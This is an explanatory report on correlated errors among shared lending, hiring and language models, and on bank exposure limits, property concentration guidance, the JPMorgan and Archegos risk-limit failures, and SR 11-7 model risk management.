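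When lenders use different models instead of sharing one, more borrowers get loans, including some unsound ones. If five lenders' models each refuse a sound borrower 10% of the time and err independently, a sound borrower who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting no loan. With a shared model, the chance is 1 in 10. If each model also accepts an unsound borrower 10% of the time, an unsound borrower who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting a loan with independent models, compared with 10% with a shared model. Using different models therefore protects sound borrowers from being refused everywhere, but lenders lose money on the additional unsound loans.

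Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and fix when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. They give most weight to the objection that using a single algorithm discards information that many algorithms would have supplied. They respond that one could combine the algorithms into a single "ensemble" that, for example, averages their scores. In theory this can do at least as well as keeping them separate, but they doubt whether it is practical.

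### Shared data and a shared vendor

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of outcome homogenization, which is the share of people whom every model fails divided by the share expected by chance. If two models each fail 10% of people, we would expect both to fail the same 1% by chance. If both fail the same 3%, the measure is 3.

One of their experiments used records of 1,000 German credit contracts. They trained one model to predict whether a borrower was a good or bad risk and another to predict whether the loan exceeded 2,000. They compared training both models on the same records with training them on separate records from the same source. They ran similar tests on US census data, with models predicting people's employment, income and health insurance. They tried four types of model and averaged 25 runs of each test.

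Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records did. The two kinds of model had almost identical error rates, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the overlap. Checking by race would also have revealed little, because in the census data the overlap was clear among individuals but close to chance among racial groups.

Direct evidence from credit records is scarce, and the obvious weakness of this evidence is that the two models predicted different things about a borrower, whereas rival lenders would predict the same thing.

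Sharing a large pre-trained model, as banks do when they rent one from a vendor, had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues found that classifiers of face photographs built on one pre-trained model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what they had expected. The classifiers built on the shared model had more failures in common when developers trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole model. Two lenders with the same base model may thus have more or less correlated errors depending on how each adapted it, so a rule that treated them as identical would sometimes be wrong.

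The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), draws on 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to decide whether to recommend them. The models turned down about 42% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

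Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, compared with roughly 1 in 6,000 under the same rough assumptions. The study's own comparison, which allows for each position's rejection rate, also found significantly more people rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

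They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions of the kind that similar people applied for to bring the chance of failing at all of them below 0.1%. Ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies that had no common screening vendor. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as frequent as chance would predict. The contrast suggests that the common vendor was responsible for the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data, but it probably overstates the vendor's effect. The made-up applications were designed to be equally appealing, which removes an ordinary reason why one person might fail repeatedly. Some applicants in the pymetrics data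 may have been unsuited to the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of whether any rejection was a mistake.

Their data also show that shared inputs can matter as much as shared models. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and every model that assessed the applicant in that time used them, so one poor performance could count against the applicant at several employers. Lenders that check the same credit bureau's file face much the same problem, even if each has built its own scoring model.

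### Language models that make the same mistakes

A bank that rents models from two vendors may not get two independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

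The 60% figure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both models fail, and it isn't the r in the variance formula. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

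Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. But neither explanation makes the models more useful as checks on one another.

For a policy on vendors, it matters more which pairs of models make the same mistakes. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. On HuggingFace, sharing a company or an underlying architecture raised agreement by about 7 or 8 points each. Accuracy also mattered. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. A bank that picks the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get less variety in errors than it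 would from two mediocre models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. In a fuller simulation, in which each employer hired one person, employers did best when they all used recent models from different companies. These models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. This finding should be weighed against Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, and it is a reason not to pursue diversity by making firms use worse models.

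The models in that study are now old, but a more recent test found a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble would need some way other than a simple vote to tell which model to believe.

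### Tests on loans and insurance

Several researchers have asked language models to make lending or insurance decisions, but most haven't measured whether the models make the same mistakes. The closest test is *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which covers three loan scenarios (a borderline mortgage, a small-business loan and a refinancing) as well as medical and academic ones. It compared four models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI, and pairs of them made the same decision 99.7% of the time on average.

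Agreement between models is welcome if their decisions are right. The scenarios gave the models rules to apply, and a bank would want every model to apply its rules the same way. But if the bank's policy is mistaken, or has a clause that language models tend to misread, buying models from four vendors would not catch the problem.

Models seem to differ more when they have to use judgment. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), language models graded assessments of how risky different merchants were. Some were consistently harsher than others, with average biases ranging from −0.33 to +0.77 points. This kind of diversity may not protect a lender, because one model can be stricter than another and still misjudge the same merchants.

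Other tests have focused on accuracy. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), 13 models attempted 300 simulated underwriting tasks and got between 30% and 88% right. Two small OpenAI models tended to recommend insurance products that were not in the guidelines, which may reflect a fault shared by that developer's models. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested the accuracy and fairness of ten models on loan approvals. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models from different families on the same insurance claims, asking whether each claim was payable and for how much.

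A researcher with the models' answers from such tests could count how often two models wrongly approve the same loan or reject the same valid claim. Kim and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers routinely count shared errors, since they already have the data. Nobody appears to have published such a count for lending or insurance.

### Simulated insurers and investors

Researchers have used simulations to study what happens to an industry when many firms make the same mistake, which experiments on individual decisions cannot show. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) simulates a market in which insurers and reinsurers cover property against catastrophes in four regions. Each firm uses one risk model to decide how much business it can safely take on. Each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three, so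 all the models are equally good.

They ran the market 400 times each with one, two, three and four such models in use, and each run lasted 333 simulated years. The same catastrophes struck at the same times in each setting, so any difference came from the number of models. They counted the episodes in which more than a tenth of firms went bankrupt.

| Risk models in use | Episodes with reinsurance | Episodes without reinsurance |
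|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 |

Moving from one model to four cut these large bankruptcy episodes by about 63% with reinsurance and 72% without it. The total number of bankruptcy episodes, large and small, hardly changed. Using more models mainly replaced a few big failures with more small ones, as the variance formula would suggest. It also raised the average number of insurers in the market from about 52 to 68. About 50% more property went uninsured with one model than with four.

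The size of the benefit depends a lot on how Heinrich and colleagues designed the models. Each one is wrong about a different region, so their worst errors never coincide. Real hurricane models draw on the same limited record of past storms and could all underestimate the risk to the same coast. The simulated benefit is therefore closer to the most that using different models could achieve than to what an insurer should expect.

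Real insurers have been moving towards less variety in the models they use. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys by Bermuda's financial regulator, which asked insurers and reinsurers there about their catastrophe models. Between 2011 and 2017, the share relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39% to 59%, and the share using models from all three main vendors fell from 21% to zero.

In other simulations, AI systems make the decisions themselves. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an ECB bulletin, compares two kinds of AI investor deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Investors that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions work best, coordinated closely but were prone to sudden mass withdrawals resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently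 from one another and were hard to predict. So systems built in the same way do not necessarily act together, and how they learn seems to matter a great deal.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models replaced some of the conventional trading programs. The more capable the models were, the more their failures to correct wrong prices tended to coincide. But overall, prices moved closer to true values as language models took over more of the trading. A regulator looking only at average results would have welcomed the change and missed the growing correlation between failures.

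Neither simulation involves granting loans or setting premiums. An investor deciding whether to sell has to guess what other investors will do, while a lender assessing a mortgage mostly has to guess whether the borrower will repay, so the results are more relevant to how banks manage their own investments than to underwriting.

### What researchers have measured in lending

The evidence from actual lending is thin, and most of it concerns older models. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that counties' house prices moved together under a shared underwriting system. This is an effect of shared approval rules and doesn't measure how often the rules were wrong. Glowacki and colleagues' comparison of two credit scores provides some indirect evidence on errors. Always taking the higher score raised default rates within each score band. That would not have happened if the two scores made identical mistakes,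 so the second score adds some independent information.

The best evidence that one vendor's models reject the same people comes from hiring, and the best evidence that different companies' language models make the same mistakes comes from exam questions. We can infer that both findings probably apply to lending to some extent, because lenders also rely on common records and on models trained on similar data, but how strongly they apply is unknown. The correlation of 0.05 used earlier is an illustration, and no one seems to have published an estimate of r for the errors of an AI lending model.

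Lenders rarely find out when they have wrongly refused someone. They see whether the people they approved repay, but the people they refused either borrow elsewhere or do not borrow at all. If a group of lenders all refuse the same sound borrowers, they may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. A lender could collect it by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would bear the losses on those who default.

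The other difficulty is that errors that depend on a recession or a flood take many years to show up, even though a lender can gather thousands of decisions in a year. Any cap based on measured correlation would have to allow for this. The model described earlier gets 1.3% of decisions wrong in most years and nearly 16% in one year out of twenty. A lender with ten years of records has a 60% chance of having seen no bad year, in which case its data would show an error rate of 1.3% and no sign of correlation.

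## How do credit exposure limits work, and do they reduce risk?

An exposure limit caps the amount a bank could lose if one borrower failed overnight and repaid nothing. The regulator sets the cap as a share of the bank's capital. This does not require estimating how likely the failure is, or knowing how often borrowers fail together, which a bank may need decades of records to learn.

### The main rules for banks

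US law limits how much a national bank can lend to any one borrower. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1995), which supervises these banks, traced the limit to the Currency Act of 1863 and noted that Congress raised it in 1982 from 10% of a bank's capital to 15%.

Under *Lending Limits* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), a bank may currently lend one borrower up to 15% of the bank's "capital and surplus". It may lend a further 10% if the borrower pledges assets that are easy to sell, such as listed shares or gold, worth at least as much as the extra loan. A bank with capital and surplus of 200 million could lend a builder 30 million unsecured, or 50 million if the builder pledged 20 million of listed shares.

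Capital and surplus combines Tier 1 capital, Tier 2 capital and money the bank has set aside for bad loans. Tier 1 is the core and absorbs losses while the bank stays in business. It consists mainly of common shares and retained profits, plus instruments such as perpetual preferred shares. Tier 2 is largely long-term debt that takes losses once a bank has failed.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards that its member countries put into national law. Its *Large exposures* standard limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. A counterparty is anyone whose failure would cost the bank money, including a bond issuer or a partner in a derivatives trade. The limit falls to 15% when both sides are global systemically important banks, the thirty or so whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. Banks must report to their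 supervisor every exposure of 10% or more, and their twenty largest exposures regardless of size. The committee published this standard in 2014. According to its *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014), countries applying the previous version, from 1991, had ended up with different limits and different ways of measuring exposures and capital.

The US version for big banks, the Federal Reserve's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018), applied at first to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets and to all US banks on the global list. The current text, in the eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits*, defines the groups slightly differently but has the same percentages as Basel.

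| | US lending limit | Basel standard | US single-counterparty limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | National banks and savings associations | Internationally active banks | The largest US banking groups |
| Ceiling | 15%, plus 10% if suitably secured | 25% | 25% |
| Ceiling between the largest institutions | None | 15% | 15% |
| Share of | Capital and surplus | Tier 1 capital | Tier 1 capital |

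All of these rules exempt at least some lending to governments. Under the Basel standard, a bank may hold any amount of government bonds. The exemption helps governments borrow, but it can be dangerous for banks. No exposure limit had capped Greek banks' holdings of their government's bonds, and when Greece restructured its debt in 2012, the losses wiped out the capital of the largest Greek banks.

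### Why the ceiling is a quarter

The main capital rules give little protection against one huge loan. Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. A bank therefore needs about the same capital for a loan of 100 to one company as for a hundred loans of 1 to similar companies. The Basel Committee acknowledges that these rules assume "infinitely granular portfolios", in which no single borrower matters. The exposure limit is meant to ensure that the bank survives as a going concern if any one counterparty suddenly fails.

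The committee does not derive the 25% figure from this stated aim, but the figure roughly fits it. Basel's minimum for Tier 1 capital is 6% of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has 80 of Tier 1 capital and 1,000 of risk-weighted assets, or 8%. If it loses a quarter of its capital, it has 60 left, which is exactly 6%. A bank that started at 7% would fall below the minimum but still be solvent.

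By 1984 Johnson Matthey Bankers, a London bank with no such protection, had lent two customers more than its capital, and the Bank of England had to organise a rescue. Britain's Banking Act of 1987 then required banks to report exposures above 10% of capital and to give notice before exceeding 25%.

The lower ceiling of 15% on lending between the largest banks has a different purpose, which is to make panic among investors less likely. If one of these banks fails, investors may suspect that others have lent heavily to it or hold similar assets, and may withdraw money from banks that are still sound. The lower ceiling reduces how much each of the other banks loses when one fails.

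The limit caps the loss from any one counterparty's failure, but not the combined loss from several. A bank may have four exposures, each equal to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, and if all four counterparties fail and repay nothing, it loses all of that capital. Much therefore depends on how regulators decide when to count two borrowers as one counterparty.

### When two borrowers count as one

A borrower could get around an exposure limit by splitting a loan between two companies it owns, so regulators make banks add together their exposures to connected counterparties. Borrowers are connected if one controls the other or if the failure of one would cause the other to fail.

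Under the Basel standard, a bank first checks whether one borrower controls another. If one owns more than half of the other's voting rights, the bank must normally treat the two as a single borrower. If neither has a majority stake in the other, the bank must still consider voting agreements, the power to appoint or remove directors, and other influence over management.

The bank then looks for economic interdependence, which means that one borrower's financial trouble would probably stop another from repaying. It does this at least wherever its exposure to one borrower exceeds 5% of its Tier 1 capital. Two borrowers may be interdependent if one gets at least half its income from the other or does at least half its spending with it. They may also be interdependent if both expect to repay from the same income and have no alternative, or if both depend on one lender for most of their funding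 and could not replace it.

Finally, the bank adds up its exposures to the connected borrowers and compares the total with the 25% ceiling. It can count two of them separately if it persuades its supervisor that one could find new customers or funding in time to survive the other's failure.

Suppose a bank with 1,000 of Tier 1 capital lends 150 to a company that owns a warehouse and 130 to the retailer that rents most of it. Neither company owns any of the other. The loans are 15% and 13% of capital, below the 25% ceiling, but both are above 5%, so the bank has to investigate whether the companies depend on each other financially. It finds that the retailer pays 70% of the rent the owner collects. If the retailer fails, the owner will probably default too. The bank must count them as one borrower owing 280, or 28% of its capital, and reduce its lending by at least 30. If the warehouse is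 in a busy port where tenants are easy to find, the bank might convince its supervisor that the owner would survive the retailer's failure, in which case it could count the loans separately.

The Federal Reserve's limits would also combine the warehouse owner and the retailer, because they use the same 50% test. Their test for control is stricter, since owning 25% of a class of voting shares is enough. But the US lending limit would probably treat the two separately. It combines borrowers who depend on each other for half their income only if they are also under common control, unless the regulator decides otherwise or another test applies.

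One such test, "direct benefit", depends on who ends up with the money. If a borrower passes a loan on to someone else, other than in a genuine purchase, the bank must count it as a loan to that person too. In one case, OCC examiners combined unsecured loans to six individuals, partly on these grounds, and found that the bank had broken the lending limit. The bank appealed to the OCC's chief counsel, whose office agreed with the examiners, and then to the agency's ombudsman.

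None of these tests would catch the earlier example of a bank that lent 1% of its capital to each of forty people working at the same mine. Each loan is far below the 5% threshold at which banks must check whether borrowers depend on each other. Under the US lending limit, an employer also doesn't count as borrowers' common source of repayment just because it pays their wages. Exposure limits cover dependence between a few large borrowers but largely miss the risk that many small borrowers could fail for the same reason.

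The rules are better at accounting for risk that moves through guarantees and pooled investments. If a bank buys a guarantee on a loan, it can reduce its exposure to the borrower, but it must add an exposure to the guarantor. Otherwise a bank could insure every loan with one company and appear to have no concentration. Banks also invest in pools of loans or bonds without always knowing who owes the money. Under the Federal Reserve's limits, a bank must treat all the issuers it cannot identify, across all such pools, as one counterparty, which gives it a good reason to find out who they are.

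The Basel standard also covers risk from people who manage a bank's money without borrowing it. If one manager runs several funds in which a bank invests, the manager's fraud could damage them all, much as one faulty model could lead to many bad loans. The bank may then have to apply the 25% ceiling to its combined investment in those funds. It may not have to if the law requires a separate custodian to hold the funds' assets, because the manager would find it harder to steal them. So whether a shared manager counts as a concentration depends on what the manager could do to the funds.

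### Insurers' investments

Insurers face similar limits on their investments. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a group of US state regulators, publishes a model law that states can adopt. In the version with fixed limits, a life insurer may generally invest no more than 3% of its admitted assets (the assets regulators allow it to count) in the securities of one issuer. The limit for a property insurer is 5%.

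These percentages are less strict than they look next to the banks' 25%, because they are shares of assets rather than capital. A life insurer with 10 billion of assets and 800 million of capital could hold 300 million of one company's bonds. If the company failed and the bonds became worthless, the insurer would lose 37.5% of its capital.

European insurers can invest more than a threshold amount in one company if they hold extra capital. Under the standard formula in the EU's Solvency II rules, the threshold for a company with a middling credit rating of BBB is 1.5% of the insurer's relevant assets, and the extra capital is 27% of anything above it. An insurer with €10 billion of such assets and €250 million of the company's bonds is €100 million over the threshold. This adds €27 million to its capital requirement for concentration, before any allowance for diversification. The requirement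 discourages concentration, but it doesn't guarantee that the insurer will survive if the company fails.

### Thresholds that only bring scrutiny

Loans on offices, shops and building sites can go bad together even if the borrowers are unconnected, because the loans all depend on the property market. In 2006 US bank regulators responded to rapid growth in this lending by setting criteria for which banks to examine more closely. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending* lists two: construction and land loans equal to at least 100% of a bank's total capital, or total commercial property loans that equal at least 300% of its capital and have grown by at least 50% in three years.

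The regulators wrote that these criteria "do not constitute limits" on lending. A bank could exceed them if it managed the risk well, for example by testing how its loans would fare in a property slump and setting its own limits. Staying below them did not guarantee that a bank was safe. The regulators also warned banks against splitting their property loans into many segments just to hide a concentration.

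Regulators had good reasons not to impose a cap. Many small banks specialise in local property, and a loan on a fully occupied block of flats is much safer than one on a speculative office tower. But the effect of a threshold that only triggers scrutiny depends on how examiners respond. A bank that ignored the guidance broke no law, though it risked a lower supervisory rating and having examiners more closely involved in its decisions.

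In *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, Bassett and Marsh (2014) tested whether the guidance changed banks' lending. They used quarterly data from 1991 to 2011, with 2,837 banks in the main analysis of commercial property loans. They measured how each bank's loan growth changed after the guidance, then compared the change at banks above the thresholds with the change at banks below them. They adjusted for each bank's earlier growth, bad loans and profits, and for economic conditions in the states where it had branches.

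After the guidance became final in December 2006, property lending grew substantially more slowly at banks above the thresholds than these factors would predict. The timing also suggests the guidance was responsible. Banks far above the thresholds began to cut back when regulators published a draft in January 2006. Those only slightly above waited for the final version, perhaps because they hoped lobbying would raise the thresholds.

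A simpler comparison gives a similar result. In 2006, growth was noticeably slower at banks with property loans of 300% to 330% of capital than at banks with 270% to 300%. In 1999, when there was no threshold, growth tended to rise with concentration.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the property market began to collapse soon after the guidance came out, so banks with the most property loans might have cut back anyway. Adjusting for statewide conditions could miss a slump in one city. Banks just below a threshold may also have slowed their lending to avoid crossing it, which would make the guidance look less effective than it was. But a property slump alone does not easily explain why banks responded differently to the draft and the final version. On balance, the study is fairly good evidence that the thresholds slowed lending.

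Examiners seem to have applied the thresholds more strictly than the text required. Bassett and Marsh cite a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The report found that examiners often treated the thresholds as strict caps. Some examiners also miscalculated a bank's property loans or capital. The strictness of a bank's limit therefore depended partly on its examiner.

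### Did less lending mean less risk?

The criteria were good at identifying banks that were likely to fail. *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* (Friend, Glenos and Nichols, 2013) found that 23% of the banks that exceeded both criteria failed during the three-year downturn, compared with 0.5% of those that exceeded neither. Banks that exceeded the construction criterion accounted for about 80% of the deposit insurance fund's losses from 2007 to 2011.

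The same figures suggest that the guidance came too late or was too weak. Nearly a quarter of the most concentrated banks failed even though regulators had told them to manage the risk. Construction loans run for years, and by December 2006 banks had already promised money for projects they could not easily abandon. More than a few banks that exceeded the criteria in 2007 kept increasing their concentrations until 2011, which the guidance allowed.

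The share of banks exceeding the levels in at least one concentration criterion fell from 31% in 2006 to 11% at the end of 2011. Some of this fall occurred because banks failed or merged. According to Bassett and Marsh, more than 35% of the banks above the 300% level at the end of 2005 had done so by the end of 2011. Most of the surviving banks that got below that level both raised capital and cut property loans.

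Bassett and Marsh measured lending, not bank failures, and excluded failed banks from their main analysis, so their results can't be used to estimate how many failures the guidance prevented. They also found that banks above the thresholds lent less to businesses generally and more to households. A bank that replaced office loans with home mortgages in 2007 still depended on property prices.

The 2006 guidance was still on the Federal Reserve's list of current guidance in February 2026. But regulators can weaken a threshold without changing its text, by giving less scrutiny to banks that exceed it, and this may be happening. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in August that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had told examiners to focus on material financial risks. A large property concentration is presumably material,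 so examiners may still pursue it.

### Risky loans that moved outside the banks

Leveraged loans go to companies that already have heavy debts, often to pay for a takeover. In guidance issued in March 2013, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve warned that debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation raised concerns in most industries. This threshold applied to each borrower's debts rather than to the bank's total exposure, and it was not a legal limit.

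Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared lenders under different degrees of supervision. They found little effect until November 2014, when regulators clarified their expectations by publishing answers to banks' questions. The largest and most closely supervised banks then cut their leveraged lending. Paul Calem, Ricardo Correa and Seung Jung Lee likewise found that risky corporate term loans fell as a share of regulated banks' new lending only after the clarification. Banks apparently cut back once they believed examiners would act.

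Much of the business moved to lenders that the guidance did not cover, such as private credit funds. Kim, Plosser and Santos found no sign that these lenders had looser standards than banks, but the lenders borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks through that borrowing.

The banks were probably still safer than if they had made the loans themselves. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of risky loans and has borrowed $50 million from a bank. The fund's investors bear the first $50 million of losses before the bank loses anything. But the bank may know little about the companies that owe the fund money, and several funds may have lent to the same companies. It is unclear whether the financial system as a whole became safer.

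The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the interagency leveraged lending guidance on December 5, 2025 (OCC, 2025). They called it "overly restrictive", according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). They also accepted that it had helped to shift lending from banks to firms outside their oversight. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn when the law firm White & Case published *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

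The guidance was also legally weak because the GAO had concluded that it was a rule, yet the agencies never submitted it to Congress, as American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* explains. Regulators can issue guidance faster than a formal rule, and their successors can withdraw it faster too.

### JPMorgan changes its measure of risk

Banks also set limits for themselves, often much tighter than the legal ones. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2012 a team in its London office was trading credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank limited the Chief Investment Office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that the office should exceed on only one trading day in twenty.

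In January the team's growing positions pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office introduced a new VaR model. The new model cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million over one weekend, according to a later report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, without any matching cut in the positions.

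JPMorgan's own review found that staff ran the new model in spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look about half as volatile as they were. The team kept adding to its positions, and the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

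The office was still breaching its other limits. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly raised the limits, disputed the measurements or let the breaches continue. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, and the trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The bank was large enough to absorb this loss, but the episode shows that when a limit depends on a model, someone can comply by changing the model. The new model may have been developed in good faith, since banks replace models for good reasons and staff had been working on this one for months. But they introduced it while the office was over its limit and under pressure to get back below it. An independent team could have run both models and kept the old limit in force until it could explain why the results differed.

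### Credit Suisse tolerates a breach

Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, made very large bets on a few companies' shares through swaps with several banks. In each swap, the bank typically bought the shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos, which deposited money, called margin, to cover possible losses. If Archegos could not pay, the bank would be left with shares that might have fallen in value.

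Credit Suisse set a limit of $20 million on its "potential exposure" to Archegos, an estimate of what it might lose if the client defaulted. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board in 2021, found that this estimate rose during 2020 to more than ten times the limit. The bank's risk staff knew about the breach. Managers discussed it with Archegos but let it continue for months. During that time, the bank also accepted margins that were low for such concentrated bets.

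In March 2021, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on Archegos's positions, while waiting for the firm to respond to a proposal for higher margins. Archegos defaulted later that month, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Unlike JPMorgan's VaR model, Credit Suisse's estimate had clearly shown the danger, but nobody with the power to stop the trading acted on it.

A loss can do more damage than its share of capital suggests. Credit Suisse's loss on Archegos was roughly a tenth of its Tier 1 capital, far below the quarter that the Basel standard treats as survivable, and the bank did survive it. But Archegos was one of several scandals that led customers to lose confidence and withdraw huge sums, and UBS took over the bank in 2023.

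### What makes a limit hold

The legal limits leave banks less room to argue about the size of an exposure. Under the Basel standard, a loan counts at its accounting value. For derivatives and collateral, banks must use formulas and discounts set by regulators, and they may not use discounts from their own models. Mortgages on a borrower's buildings don't reduce the exposure. These measures are crude and sometimes overstate the danger, but a trading desk cannot quickly lower its measured exposure by changing a model.

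A limit's effect also depends on what happens after a breach. Under the Basel standard, a bank must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly. The Federal Reserve allows 90 days for causes such as a fall in the bank's capital or a merger of two borrowers, but the bank normally may not extend more credit to that counterparty in the meantime. Under the US lending limit, a bank generally has 30 days to act if a loan exceeds the limit because its collateral lost value. Credit Suisse's internal limit evidently had no such automatic effect, since the bank could keep trading with Archegos and paying it money.

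There is little evidence that the legal limits prevent bank failures. They apply to every large bank at once, so there is no group of similar banks without limits to compare against. They also seldom force a large bank to change anything. *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that before the Federal Reserve adopted its limits, it found very few exposures above even 5% of Tier 1 capital among the firms they would cover. Banks may have learned from long experience of similar rules to stay well below the limits, or they may have spread their lending for their own reasons.

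The case for a hard limit therefore rests more on arithmetic than on statistical evidence. If a bank correctly measures its exposure to each borrower and keeps it below a quarter of its capital, no single borrower's failure can directly cost it more than that. This guarantee is valuable but narrow, because the bank can still make thousands of small loans that depend on the same property market. The thresholds meant to deal with that problem have had mixed results.

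A limit on each bank's lending also cannot control a client's total borrowing across banks. Archegos had built up similar positions with several other banks and misled them about the size of its holdings, for which a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Each bank could measure only its own exposure, not the total. When Archegos defaulted, the banks all had the same shares to sell, and together they lost more than $10 billion.

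## What do bank and insurance supervisors require of a firm that uses models?

The law limits how much a bank may lend to one borrower, but the bank decides how far to rely on one model. Supervisors' guidance covers model risk management, which is how a firm tests, documents, monitors and governs its models. The US guidance changed in April 2026 and now excludes the newest kinds of AI.

### SR 11-7, the guidance from 2011 to 2026

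The Federal Reserve and the OCC published SR 11-7 in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The guidance is no longer in force, but writers on AI governance still often cite it as the template.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include someone's judgment, provided the output was quantitative. A credit score clearly met this definition, but it was unclear whether a written summary of a borrower's accounts did. The agencies saw model risk as coming either from errors in a model or from a bank's misuse of a sound one, for example to approve restaurant loans with a score developed for car loans.

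Validation meant checking that a model worked as intended, in three steps. Validators first assessed what the guidance called conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design made sense and had good evidence behind it. They then monitored the model in use, for instance by checking whether new applicants still resembled the ones in its training data. Finally, they compared its predictions with what happened. Validators were generally supposed to have no stake in the model's approval, and banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year.

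Comparing predictions with results is difficult because validators often can't tell from one year's results whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers will default this year, which is 100 people, and 160 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, and the validators could be almost certain that the model was wrong. But if the correlation between defaults is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 157, and 160 defaults would be unremarkable.

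SR 11-7's best-known idea was "effective challenge", which meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. The agencies said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst whom the trading desk can ignore has no influence.

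JPMorgan had a model review group when its Chief Investment Office replaced its value-at-risk model in January 2012. According to the bank's own inquiry, there was some evidence that the group hurried its review under pressure from the office, and the group may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws as a result. The bank had the review procedure that SR 11-7 called for, but the reviewers apparently lacked the influence that the guidance also called for.

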